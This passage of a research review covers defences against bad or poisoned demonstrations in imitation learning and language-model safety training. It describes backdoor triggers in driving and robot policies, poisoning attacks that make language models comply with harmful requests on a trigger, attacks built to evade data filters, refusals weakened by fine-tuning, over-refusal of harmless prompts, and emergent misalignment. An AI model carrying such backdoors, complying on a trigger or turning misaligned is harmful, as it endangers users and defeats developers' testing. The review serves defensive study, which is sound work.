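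Some methods therefore evaluate each demonstration as a whole. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) gives each demonstration a single weight, and lowers the weight of those that make the learned policy more random. On a 5-by-5 grid with two correct demonstrations and one adversarial one, the method gave the adversarial one a weight of zero. On two standard control tasks, it also kept its accuracy while correct demonstrations were in the majority, but did no better than a random policy once adversarial ones outnumbered them. It can detect demonstrators who act at random even when they are the majority, because it penalises randomness. By the same logic, it would have difficulty detecting a group of tailgaters who all keep the same short gap.

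In *Divide and Repair*, Dasgupta (2023) took 1,000 recorded landings of a simulated spacecraft and varied both the share of runs altered and the share of actions altered within each. Altering 30% of the runs had little effect on the cloned policy's reward, but at 60% and 90% the reward fell steeply. It also fell as more of each run was altered. Even a low share of altered actions may do harm, since Dasgupta warns that an adversary can alter just a few actions at key moments and leave the run looking very similar to a clean one.

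Whole-run methods have become more important as datasets have grown. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that large collections rely on many human teachers whose skill varies. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) assumes that the developer has a small set of verified clean runs. It trains a classifier to tell these from the main dataset, and gives more weight to runs that resemble the verified ones. If a share α of the runs is bad, clean runs need a weight of 1/(1 − α) to count as much as they would in clean data, or 1.67 when α is 40%. The method caps weights at 2, so it can fully correct for contamination only up to 50%.

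In tests on simulated robots, the method kept more than 80% of its clean-data reward with up to 60% of runs corrupted, and it beat plain cloning in most cases. On one robot, its reward stayed high even when every training run was corrupted. Filtering can't explain that result because there were no clean runs to weight more heavily, so some of the method's advantage over plain cloning may have another cause. As in the 2022 tests, most of the corruption was random noise.

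### Failures that appear only on a trigger

Poisoning can also leave a policy's ordinary performance intact. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) cloned policies that drive a simulated racing car from camera images. They altered a small share of the training images, but none of the recorded actions, so that the policy would link a visual mark, called the *trigger*, to accelerating.

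| Training data | Average reward without the trigger | How often the policy accelerates when it sees the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 841 | 31% |
| 2.31% poisoned | 839 | 96% |

A developer who tested the poisoned policy on an ordinary track would find nothing wrong with it. The harm depends on when the trigger appears. In a test with at most 100 triggered steps per drive, triggers at random moments lowered the average reward from 833 to 795, while triggers at moments chosen by the attacker lowered it to −4,732.

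A person checking these demonstrations would probably approve them, because the driving is good. They would also pass methods that evaluate only the driving. The mark doesn't change feature expectations based on speed and following distance, so the poisoned runs don't stretch a convex hull, and a depth rule has no basis for excluding them. Counting how many drivers support a behaviour doesn't help here either, because the attacker has added a link between an image and an action, not a new way of driving.

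Robust Behavior Cloning would not reliably remove the link either, although Kalra and colleagues tested only plain cloning. At ε = 2.31%, its batches hold up to 14 pairs, and about 72% of batches that size contain no marked image. A policy that responds to the trigger and one that ignores it can have the same loss on every unmarked batch. The median difference between their losses is then zero, as it was for the two policies in the fog example.

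Breakdown points miss this kind of failure because they measure only gross error. For a cloned policy, the natural measure of error is the average difference from the expert over the situations the expert meets. The trigger appears in none of those situations, so the average leaves out how the policy responds to it. A policy can match the expert perfectly by this measure and still do whatever the attacker wants when the trigger appears. If the breakdown point were instead defined over every image an attacker might show the car, the cloned policies had broken down at 2.31% corruption or less, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that breakdown point by ordinary testing.

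Newer robots often use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models are also vulnerable to poisoned demonstrations. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports that poisoning 1% of the demonstrations is enough to make such a robot carry out a whole task chosen by the attacker. In *TMT* (2026), the attacker's trigger cut the success rate on the robot's intended task to between 0% and 0.4% in three attacks.

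Since ordinary tests don't reveal a trigger, some defences monitor the robot while it works. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) looks for parts of the image that attract unusual attention inside the model, masks them, and reconstructs the image without them. *TMT* learns what the model's internal activity looks like when no trigger is present and raises an alarm when that activity changes. The table shows its results on seven unseen tasks.

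| What the attack does | Attacks detected | False alarms in normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupts the task | 100% | 0.6% |
| Redirects the robot to another goal | 83% | 8.6% |
| Makes the gripper open | 74% | 0% |

Redirection is harder to notice than disruption because each movement is normal and only the goal is wrong. One existing anomaly detector caught every disruptive attack but only 15% of the redirections. *TMT* also describes a way to retrain a poisoned model. Retraining restored the success rate to between 92% and 96% when the trigger was present, and changed ordinary performance by at most 2.2 percentage points. But it uses pairs of images with and without the trigger, so the developer must already have found the trigger.

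## Finding and removing bad demonstrations before learning

A developer can also screen the demonstrations before learning. They score each demonstration, remove or repair those with suspicious scores, and train an ordinary learner on the resulting set. The same screen can therefore be used whether the learner builds a convex hull or clones a policy. Its value depends on which bad demonstrations it can find and how many good ones it discards.

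### Distance from the bulk

The simplest score is the z-score, which is a value's distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation. A common rule flags anything above 2.5. Suppose nine good drivers have top speeds of 30, 31 and so on up to 38 metres per second, and a tenth recording gives a false 60. The mean is then 36.6 and the standard deviation 8.6, so the false speed has a z-score of 2.7 and the rule flags it. A second false 60 raises the mean to 38.7 and the standard deviation to 10.8. Both false speeds then have a z-score of 1.97, so the rule flags neither.

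In what statisticians call *masking*, bad points shift the mean and inflate the spread until none of them looks unusual. In a small enough sample, a single point can mask itself. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives an example with five measurements, in which a misplaced decimal point turns 6.31 into 63.1. The wrong value's z-score is only 1.79, the highest possible in a sample of five.

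*Swamping* is the opposite error, in which bad points make good ones look unusual. Suppose the true limit is 40 and four bad drivers, each with a top speed of 44, join the nine good ones. The mean is now 37.1. A filter that removes whoever is farthest from the mean first removes the driver at 30, who is 7.1 away, because the bad drivers are 6.9 away. Each removal raises the mean, so the filter next removes the drivers at 31, 32 and 33 and keeps all four bad ones.

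The usual remedy is to measure distance from the median and replace the standard deviation with 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. The two false speeds of 60 then each score 5.6. A filter that removes the four drivers farthest from the median removes exactly the four at 44. Robust fits also help in regression. In an example from *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026), a classical fit produced both masking and swamping, while a robust fit produced neither.

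With several features, the counterpart of the z-score is the Mahalanobis distance,

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the average and Σ the covariance. Rousseeuw and Hubert apply it to the body and brain weights of 28 animal species. Three dinosaurs stretch the fitted ellipse so much that they end up near its boundary, but the minimum covariance determinant exposes them. The dinosaurs are correct records of a different kind of animal, and Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend investigating outliers before deciding to delete them.

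### Spectral filtering

Distance from the average is a weaker score when demonstrations have many features. Suppose there are 100 independent features, each with a variance of 1, and an attacker shifts 5% of the demonstrations by 5 units in one direction. Good demonstrations are typically about 10 units from the average and bad ones about 11.2. A cut-off at 11.2 would catch only about half of the bad demonstrations and remove nearly twice as many good ones as bad ones.

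*Spectral filtering* finds the direction in which the data vary most and removes the points farthest out along it. Along the attacker's direction, the variance is 2.2 instead of 1, and the bad demonstrations are on average 4.75 units from the mean. The method needs a lot of data. With only 100 demonstrations, chance alone would produce a direction with a variance of almost 4, and the attack would hardly stand out.

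Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, apply the idea to the pull that each example exerts on a model:

1. Train the model on all the data.
2. For each example i, compute the gradient g_i of its loss, which gives the direction and strength of its pull on the model's parameters, and subtract the average gradient ḡ.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred gradients vary most.
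4. Give each example the score τ_i = ((g_i − ḡ) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, retrain, and repeat.

Bad examples can change the model a lot only if their gradients are large and point in a similar direction, which increases the variance of the gradients in that direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues assume strong contamination and good gradients with a variance of at most σ² in every direction. They prove that, with probability at least 90%, the method ends near a point where the average good gradient is at most of order σ√ε, where ε is the share of bad examples. This bound doesn't grow with the number of parameters d, whereas simple outlier removal works only if the share of bad examples is at most about 1/√d.

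In a spam detection test with 4,137 training emails and 5,116 features, the error rate was 3% without bad data. With 1% bad data, the worst attack raised the method's error rate to 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other defences. In separate regression tests, filters based on distance or loss often did worse than no filter, because they removed mostly good data.

Masking can still affect Sever. With 3% bad data, its error reached 13.5% under the worst attack. The model classified some of the planted emails correctly at first, so they had no gradient and a score near zero. They stood out only after the filter had removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% for all six attacks that had caused this problem.

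These experiments measured prediction errors and did not use demonstrations. A developer could use the gradients of a behavior cloning loss in the same way, but the filter might also remove good demonstrations. For example, if six good drivers cross a solid line to pass a bus, their demonstrations also push the policy in a common direction.

### Disagreement with a held-out model

Another score measures how badly a policy trained on the other demonstrations predicts a given one. The developer divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains a policy on nine, and computes the average −log π(a | s) for each demonstration in the tenth. An isolated error gets a high score because nothing in the other nine parts resembles it.

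Repeated errors are harder to find because the other parts of the data contain copies. Suppose a junction appears in only three recordings, and two of them show the same planted manoeuvre. A model trained without the good recording learns only the planted manoeuvre there, so it gives the good one a probability of zero. A model trained without one of the planted recordings gives the planted manoeuvre a probability of one half. The good recording therefore looks the worst of the three. Keeping each contributor's demonstrations in one part prevents this if both planted recordings came from the same contributor.

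### Whether finding defects improves the policy

*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested seven scores for selecting demonstrations, using a simulated robot arm that carries an object to a goal. In each test, 40% of the demonstrations were defective. For each score, Bedi trained a policy on 150 of the demonstrations it kept and ran the policy 50 times.

When the defects were shaky movements, loops or early endings, an outlier detector that uses only actions ranked a clean demonstration above a defective one 97% of the time. Filtering with it raised the policy's success rate from 55% to 71%, almost as high as with perfect filtering. In another test, the robot in the defective demonstrations dropped the object partway. This defect is closer to a safety violation because it is one wrong action at a crucial moment.

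| Score used to filter | Clean ranked above defective | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the most similar trajectories | 86% | 48% |
| Agreement with typical trajectories | 76% | 37% |
| Outlier detector on actions | 54% | 35% |
| Smoothness of movement | 24% | 27% |
| No filter | – | 36% |
| Perfect filter | – | 63% |

Random ranking would score 50% in the first column, so the smoothness score tended to rank defective demonstrations above good ones. Even the best score recovered less than half of the lost success. Bedi chose the defects partly to distinguish scores based on actions from scores based on positions. Bedi also averaged over only three training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

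Filtering by smoothness can still help with other defects. *Learning from the Best* (2026) reports that it often matches or beats training on all the data. The filter probably removes demonstrations by clumsy operators, but it can miss a driver who tailgates smoothly. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026) reports that scoring each phase of a task separately, which could in principle catch errors at crucial moments, was not the best strategy on any of three tasks.

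### Influence on later behaviour

Recent methods therefore judge demonstrations by what the trained policy does. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining it. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, define the influence of demonstration i as

Ψ_i = −∇Vᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i,

where V is the policy's expected return, ℓ_i is the cloning loss on the demonstration, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. They estimate it from test runs, each of which counts +1 if the robot succeeds and −1 if it fails. For every action in a run, they estimate how much extra weight on the demonstration would raise that action's probability. They add up these effects, multiply the total by the run's +1 or −1, and average over the runs. A demonstration that mostly encouraged the actions taken in failed runs gets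 a low score.

Agia and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks with 300 demonstrations each, and on three tasks with a real robot arm. In one of the real tasks, the robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest lifted it. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. A policy trained on all the data always slid the bin and always failed. Selecting demonstrations by influence raised the success rate to 84–88%. Two scores that also included demonstration quality were lower for the lifting demonstrations because those varied more, and policies trained on demonstrations selected by those scores kept sliding the bin.

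*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) presents Demo-SCORE, which also starts with test runs. It trains a small classifier to predict from the robot's state whether a run will succeed, then keeps the demonstrations with an above-average predicted chance of success. On a simulated task of fitting a square nut over a peg, this raised the average success rate from 80% to 94%. Ten test runs at each stage of training were enough to reach 92%. On four tasks with real robots, the success rate rose by almost 30 percentage points on average.

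Both papers measured task success, not safety. A developer could score a run as −1 whenever it breaks a constraint, but this would catch only violations that occur during testing. If a policy breaks a constraint in 1% of its runs, 25 test runs have only a 22% chance of including a violation. A policy with a hidden trigger would probably show no violations in testing.

Influence scores can also miss bad demonstrations that mask each other, because the scores usually consider one demonstration at a time. For example, a convex hull might be learned from good drivers at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) and two bad drivers at (9, 9). Removing one bad driver leaves the hull unchanged, because the other is at the same point. Removing the good driver at (4, 0) shrinks the hull's area from 36 to 18. Scoring drivers by their influence on the learned safe set would therefore make this good driver look more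 suspicious than either bad one.

*Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) reports the same two problems in regression. A leave-one-out score missed many influential points and, in one example, flagged nearly all the harmless ones. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) considers removing points one at a time and recomputing the scores after each removal. That wouldn't help with this hull, because the first driver removed would be a good one. Testing pairs would work, but an attacker can add a third copy, and 200 demonstrations contain about 2 × 10¹⁶ groups of ten, which is too many to test.

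### Checks against a small trusted set

Masking happens when bad data distort the standard they are judged against. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) distinguishes fixed filters, which the attacker's data can't change, from filters computed on the contaminated data, which an attacker can shift. A developer can build a fixed filter by computing it from a few verified demonstrations. With the nine good drivers as the verified set, the mean speed is 34 and the standard deviation is 2.7. A speed of 60 then has a z-score of 9.5 and a speed of 44 has a z-score of 3.7, however many copies the attacker adds.

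The trusted set can also replace the test runs in an influence score. A demonstration is then suspicious if giving it more weight would make the policy worse at predicting the trusted demonstrations. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) scores each state–action pair by its largest influence on any one validation demonstration, because an average would undervalue a pair that matters only in a rare situation. In simulation, its success rates were up to 23.2% better than those of similarity-based methods, and on real robots they were up to 30.0% better. These tests also measured only task success.

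A small trusted set omits many safe manoeuvres. If 3% of good drivers cross a solid line to pass a bus, there is a 54% chance that none of 20 trusted drivers does. A strict filter would then remove every recording of the manoeuvre.

### Safe demonstrations at the edge

Filtering out unusual demonstrations is especially risky when learning safe sets. The demonstrations closest to a limit show where it lies, and bad demonstrations are often just beyond it. Suppose a very large number of safe drivers are spread evenly over the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Each corner has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.83 from the average. An unsafe driver at (2.5, 2.5), whose coordinates sum to 5, above the limit of 4, is closer to the average, at 2.47.

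Any cut-off that removes this driver also removes the safe drivers at all three corners, including those who never speed or tailgate. With a cut-off at 2.47, the highest speeding total among the remaining safe drivers falls from 4 to 3.67, but unsafe drivers with costs of almost 5 can still pass. Robust estimates don't help, because there are so many good drivers that a single bad one doesn't distort the estimates in the first place.

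Demonstrations near the edge of what is safe are also valuable for policies trained by behavior cloning. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) steers experts towards dangerous situations while they demonstrate, which produces safer policies. A filter that removed unusual situations would discard the demonstrations this method is designed to collect.

Measuring harm directly avoids the problem. In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that gives every object a health of 100 and lowers it when the object is exposed to too much force, heat or liquid. They recorded people controlling a robot in five household tasks, and removed every demonstration in which any object's health fell below 95. Unlike most studies of screening, theirs measured how often the robot completed a task safely, as well as how often it completed the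 task at all. A policy trained on all the demonstrations wiped a table successfully in every test, but only 35% of its runs were safe. Filtering substantially raised the share of safe completions.

They also moved two of the learned skills to a real robot and ran 20 trials with each policy. The policy trained on filtered data behaved unsafely in 15% of trials, compared with 75% for one trained without damage information. The comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because the filtered data also included demonstrations by people who could see the damage as it happened, and the other policy's data did not.

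*DiscoDemo* (2026) applies a similar check to program-generated demonstrations, rejecting those in which the robot makes forbidden contact or displaces a container. Rejection reduced unsafe contact in the demonstrations more than penalising such contact during generation did, and doing both reduced it further. Both systems require someone to specify in advance what counts as harm. This suits physical damage, but a developer who could specify every constraint this way would not need to learn them from demonstrations.

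### Repairing demonstrations

Removing a whole demonstration because of one faulty sensor reading wastes the rest of it. In *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) repair such readings instead. They compress the recorded states and actions with autoencoders, then compare the density of the data around each point with the density around its neighbours. They trust the half of the states and the half of the actions that look most normal. They then train diffusion models, which learn to turn noisy data back into clean data, on the pairs in which they trust both the state and the action. One model restores a suspicious action from its trusted state, and the other restores a suspicious state from its trusted action. If both look suspicious, they discard the pair.

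In a simulated task where a robot arm picks up an object, one study added random noise to 20% of the states and, independently, 20% of the actions. Plain cloning succeeded 44% of the time when trained on the noisy data and 91% when trained on the repaired data. The result depended heavily on how much of the data the researchers trusted.

| Share trusted | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 54% |
| 70% | 85% |
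| 50% | 91% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 30% | 3% |

Trusting the demonstrations too much leaves noise in the diffusion models' training data, and trusting them too little discards too many. The repair also failed to help when the noise was spread uniformly, because the density check could not detect it.

All these tests used artificial noise and measured success or reward, not violations. Chen, Yong and Sun say that their method doesn't correct demonstrations that are poor but accurately recorded. A tailgater's recording is one example, since his actions fit his situation and there is no noise to remove. Repair could also hide a violation. If the model changes a true speed of 45 metres per second to 35, the recording looks safe although the driver was not. A repaired demonstration is also weak evidence for a learner of constraints, because it shows a model's estimate of typical driving rather than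 how someone actually drove.

### What a wrong decision costs

| Response | If the demonstration was good | If the demonstration was bad |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | The learner may lose its only example of a rare safe manoeuvre | No harm remains |
| Give it less weight | The learner loses part of the evidence | A cloned policy copies a little of it, and a convex hull includes all of it |
| Repair it | The learner gets an altered version of a correct recording | A failed repair can make it look typical |
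| Ask a person | The developer pays for the reviewer's time | The reviewer may approve it |

Reweighted cloning gives suspicious steps less weight, which makes sense for a learner that averages. It doesn't help a learner that fits a convex hull, because a point with a weight of 0.01 extends the hull as far as it would with full weight. Nor does it stop a single demonstration from ruling out a constraint in maximum-likelihood inference, because a likelihood of zero raised to the power 0.01 is still zero.

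Suppose a demonstration is bad with probability p, and let L be the harm from keeping a bad demonstration and G the harm from removing a good one. Removing the demonstration is better when pL > (1 − p)G. If L is 20 times G, the developer should remove anything with more than a 4.8% chance of being bad. But G varies a lot between tasks. In one of Agia and colleagues' simulated tasks, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, while in another, about 15% of the data was enough.

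Human review is worthwhile mainly when both kinds of mistake do substantial harm. If G is 1, L is 20 and p is 50%, the average loss is 0.5 from removing the demonstration and 10 from keeping it, so a reliable review whose effort counts as a loss of 0.1 is better than either. But reviewers aren't always reliable. Chen, Lessing and colleagues describe manual filtering as slow and error-prone, and note that even experts can find it hard to tell which demonstrations a robot will copy badly.

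Filters work best when the learner can tolerate the bad demonstrations they miss. Suppose 10 of 200 demonstrations are bad and a filter catches each with 95% probability, independently of the others. It catches all ten about 60% of the time, so a convex hull of the remaining demonstrations has a 40% chance of including at least one bad one. A depth rule that requires three supporting demonstrations tolerates two misses, which lowers the chance of failure to about 1%.

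### Attackers who know the filter

An attacker who knows the filter can design demonstrations to pass it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24% with 3% poisoned data, despite a range of common filters. Many earlier attacks, which were not designed to evade these filters, had little effect against them.

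Filters can still force an attacker to add more false demonstrations. Suppose 1,000 good drivers have an average top speed of 34 m/s, no car can exceed 60 m/s, and an attacker wants to raise the average by 1 m/s. Without a filter, the attacker needs 40 false recordings at 60 m/s, about 4% of the enlarged set. If a fixed filter rejects anything above 40 m/s, the attacker needs 200 at 40 m/s, about 17% of the set, and may have trouble adding that many unnoticed.

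Filtering helps less if the learner adopts the highest demonstrated speed as its limit. One false recording still raises the limit, although to 40 rather than 60. The filter's cut-off then determines how fast the car may go, and the developer had to choose that cut-off without knowing the true limit.

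## Safety training of language models with bad examples

A language model gets most of its abilities from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. Developers then *fine-tune* the model, training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples so that it answers ordinary questions and refuses harmful ones. They can't list every harmful request in advance, so the model has to infer from examples which requests to refuse. Bad examples can enter the training data at either stage.

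### How a language model learns to refuse

The most direct method of safety training uses demonstrations, each a prompt with its answer. Developers usually fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, as Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. This is a form of behaviour cloning in which the model learns to imitate written answers instead of steering actions.

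Other methods use comparisons. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, or the less harmful one. The usual model of these choices, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each answer y a score r(y) and assumes that

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A lead of 2.2 points then means a 90% chance of preferring y₁. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers fit a reward model to the recorded choices and train the language model to earn high scores from it. If annotators judge harm separately from helpfulness, as *CourtGuard* (2026) reports of the public dataset BeaverTails, developers can also fit a *cost model* to the judgements of harm and keep its expected value under a threshold, as in a CMDP.

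Most of this training produces no learned safe set that anyone could examine, though Chen, As and Krause do train the faces of one. Otherwise, the limits exist only in how the model answers, so a developer has to look for them by trying prompts. Knowledge from pretraining also helps the model refuse requests unlike any in its safety data, but it can generalise wrongly even when every label is right. Xue and colleagues find that models learn to treat harmless wording in harmful prompts as a cue for refusing, and then refuse harmless requests that contain the same wording.

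### Refusals can weaken without a single bad example

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that even modest fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety, according to *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026). Researchers now use very small harmful datasets as a standard test. *RefusalGuard* (2026), for example, tests defences by fine-tuning safety-trained models on only 10 harmful examples.

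When a model is fine-tuned on only ten bad examples, they are a negligible share of all its training data but 100% of the fine-tuning set, so no other examples in that stage counteract them. A contamination fraction should therefore be reported with the training stage it covers as well as its unit.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data contains no harmful examples. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests on seven chat models using LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, weakened refusal in all 21 runs. Two similar datasets, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, did so in 18 and 15 of 21 runs. Median compliance with harmful requests rose by 22, 22 and 15 percentage points, respectively, for the three datasets.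 Training on narrow tasks mostly changed compliance by a few points, but one set of maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model. Results also varied by up to 26 points between runs with the same model and data but different random seeds.

The contamination fraction was zero, so a breakdown point can't describe this failure. The model had learned to refuse in an earlier stage of training, and harmless data were enough to damage that behavior. A likely reason is that instruction data consist mostly of examples of the model doing what the user asks.

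The damage seems to affect what the model does more than what it can recognise. A simple linear classifier can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's internal activity, as the title of that paper indicates. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) also distinguishes recognising harm from refusing. Similarly, in constraint learning, Liu and colleagues found that a policy may break a learned constraint even when the constraint is correct.

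### A fixed number of poisoned documents

An outsider who can't touch the fine-tuning data may still be able to place text on the web, where it could be collected for pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much text an attacker would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard training set had about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so larger models also saw more clean text. Each set included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

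The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Without the trigger, the models still produced coherent text.

If m bad documents are enough to defeat a learner regardless of the number n of good ones, its breakdown point as a share of the data is m/(n + m), which falls towards zero as n grows. This is true of the convex hull with m = 1, and of a depth rule with a fixed count k with m = k. It isn't true of the median, because the number of bad points the median can tolerate grows with the data. For this attack, m is somewhere between 101 and 250 at all sizes tested.

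A safety standard that limits the poisoned share of training data would therefore allow different numbers of poisoned documents for different models. If a developer guaranteed that at most 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned, the smallest model's standard training set could contain about 71 poisoned documents of average length (1,680 tokens), too few for the attack. The largest model's set could contain about 1,550, about six times as many as the attack needs. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to control about 0.27% of DOLMA, a representative pretraining dataset. This is about 1,700 times the share that was enough to attack the largest model.

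Clean text probably fails to dilute the attack because it doesn't contain the trigger. Nearly all the documents that do contain it are bad, however large the rest of the collection is.

Souly and colleagues also tested whether poisoned examples could make a model comply with harmful requests, which breaks a safety limit in a way that producing gibberish does not. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, on a mixture of ordinary instructions, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests that contained a trigger and were paired with compliant answers. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined how often the trigger worked, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The model still refused when the trigger was absent or slightly different, so ordinary tests would miss the fault, as with the cloned racing policies that accelerated at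 a visual mark. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave the same pattern.

The models in the pretraining experiment did not receive the safety training that a commercial model does, so it is unclear whether the planted behaviour would survive it. Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on this question as inconclusive. They also leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data, so the figure of 250 documents may not hold generally.

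### Wrong labels in public safety datasets

Safety datasets contain many accidental errors. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) searched eleven sets of labels with an algorithm that compares each label with those of the most similar texts. The algorithm flagged an average of 6.16% of the labels as wrong. The table shows the four sets of chatbot conversations.

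| Dataset | Labels flagged as wrong |
|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.5% |
| BeaverTails | 7.0% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.4% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.1% |

The errors go in both directions. One conversation labeled safe lists insults for French people, and one labeled unsafe tells the user that hacking Amazon is illegal. The percentages are estimates because people did not check every flagged label. The algorithm also assumes that similar texts have the same true label, so it may flag correct labels on borderline texts and miss mistakes that annotators make consistently.

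Many labels also correctly pick the better of two answers when neither is good. For the "harmless" part of Anthropic's dataset, annotators saw two answers and identified the more harmful one, so the other became the chosen answer even if both were harmful. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 of these chosen conversations. They rated 43.7% as harmful, 44.5% as harmless only because the model had failed to give a useful answer, and 11.8% as acceptable.

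The training method determines whether those harmful answers are contamination. A reward model learns only that the chosen answer was less harmful than the other, which may well be true. But developers often start by fine-tuning on the chosen answers, as Chehbouni and colleagues did in their experiments. This step treats every chosen answer as a demonstration, so about 44% of the demonstrations from the "harmless" part are bad.

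Kumar and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, classify the answers in two datasets and found that 82.2% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe. An unsafe answer can still be the safer of two, so they go too far in calling these labels effectively inverted. In the other dataset, from Anthropic, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, probably in part because most of that dataset compares answers for helpfulness, not harm.

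Borderline cases may have no true label. *CourtGuard* notes that the annotators of BeaverTails agreed with one another on only 81.68% of safety labels. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), every pair of AI annotators also disagreed on 10% to 20% of BeaverTails samples. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, used three AI models to relabel 32,460 samples from nine datasets. All three models agreed on only 62% of the samples, counting differences over the type of harm as disagreements. A contamination fraction of, say, 7% therefore depends partly on whose judgement the developer adopts.

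The choice of judge for preference labels can change how often a model refuses harmless prompts without making it noticeably safer. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compares models trained on the same 465 preference pairs, labelled by two different judges. One model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts and the other 45.6%. They refused toxic prompts at nearly the same rate, 85.0% and 84.8% respectively.

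### When wrong answers cause wider misbehaviour

Bad demonstrations can also affect a model's behavior on topics they don't mention. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It matters for constraint learning because bad examples can weaken many constraints at once, not only the ones they violate.

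Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad answers, then asked it 44 questions, such as how to make money quickly. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the training answers were wrong. With insecure code, it appeared at 75% and was still mild. Ten of the 44 questions were about health, which may partly explain the lower figure for health advice.

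Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into recognisable features, and found a feature that responds to speech by morally dubious characters. This feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in the tests. A developer who relied on those tests would conclude that 5% was harmless.

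In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets with 10% to 90% correct answers about coding, finance, health and law. They report noticeable moral misalignment only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong, and none for coding. In their conclusion, however, they warn that safety drops dramatically at 10%. The reported results support the 75% figure better than the 10% figure.

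These thresholds are too uncertain to serve as breakdown points. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that measured rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-offs, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Wrong answers may also not be the cause. *Position* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual preferences, in one case about aesthetics. Between 4.5% and 5.9% of these models' coherent answers counted as misaligned, compared with about 4% in an earlier study that used insecure code.

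The shares are still far higher than 0.00016%. In these experiments, the training data also included correct answers to similar questions, whereas no clean examples contradict a planted trigger. Clean data seem to help when they contradict the bad data, but simply adding more clean data seems to do little.

### Preference labels flipped at random

Attackers can corrupt preference comparisons as well as demonstrations. According to Souly and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a trigger by poisoning the human feedback used to train a reward model, and Fu and colleagues (2024) found that such attacks also work on other kinds of preference learning. Neither study examined how success depends on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so it is unclear whether a constant number of poisoned comparisons is also enough for these attacks.

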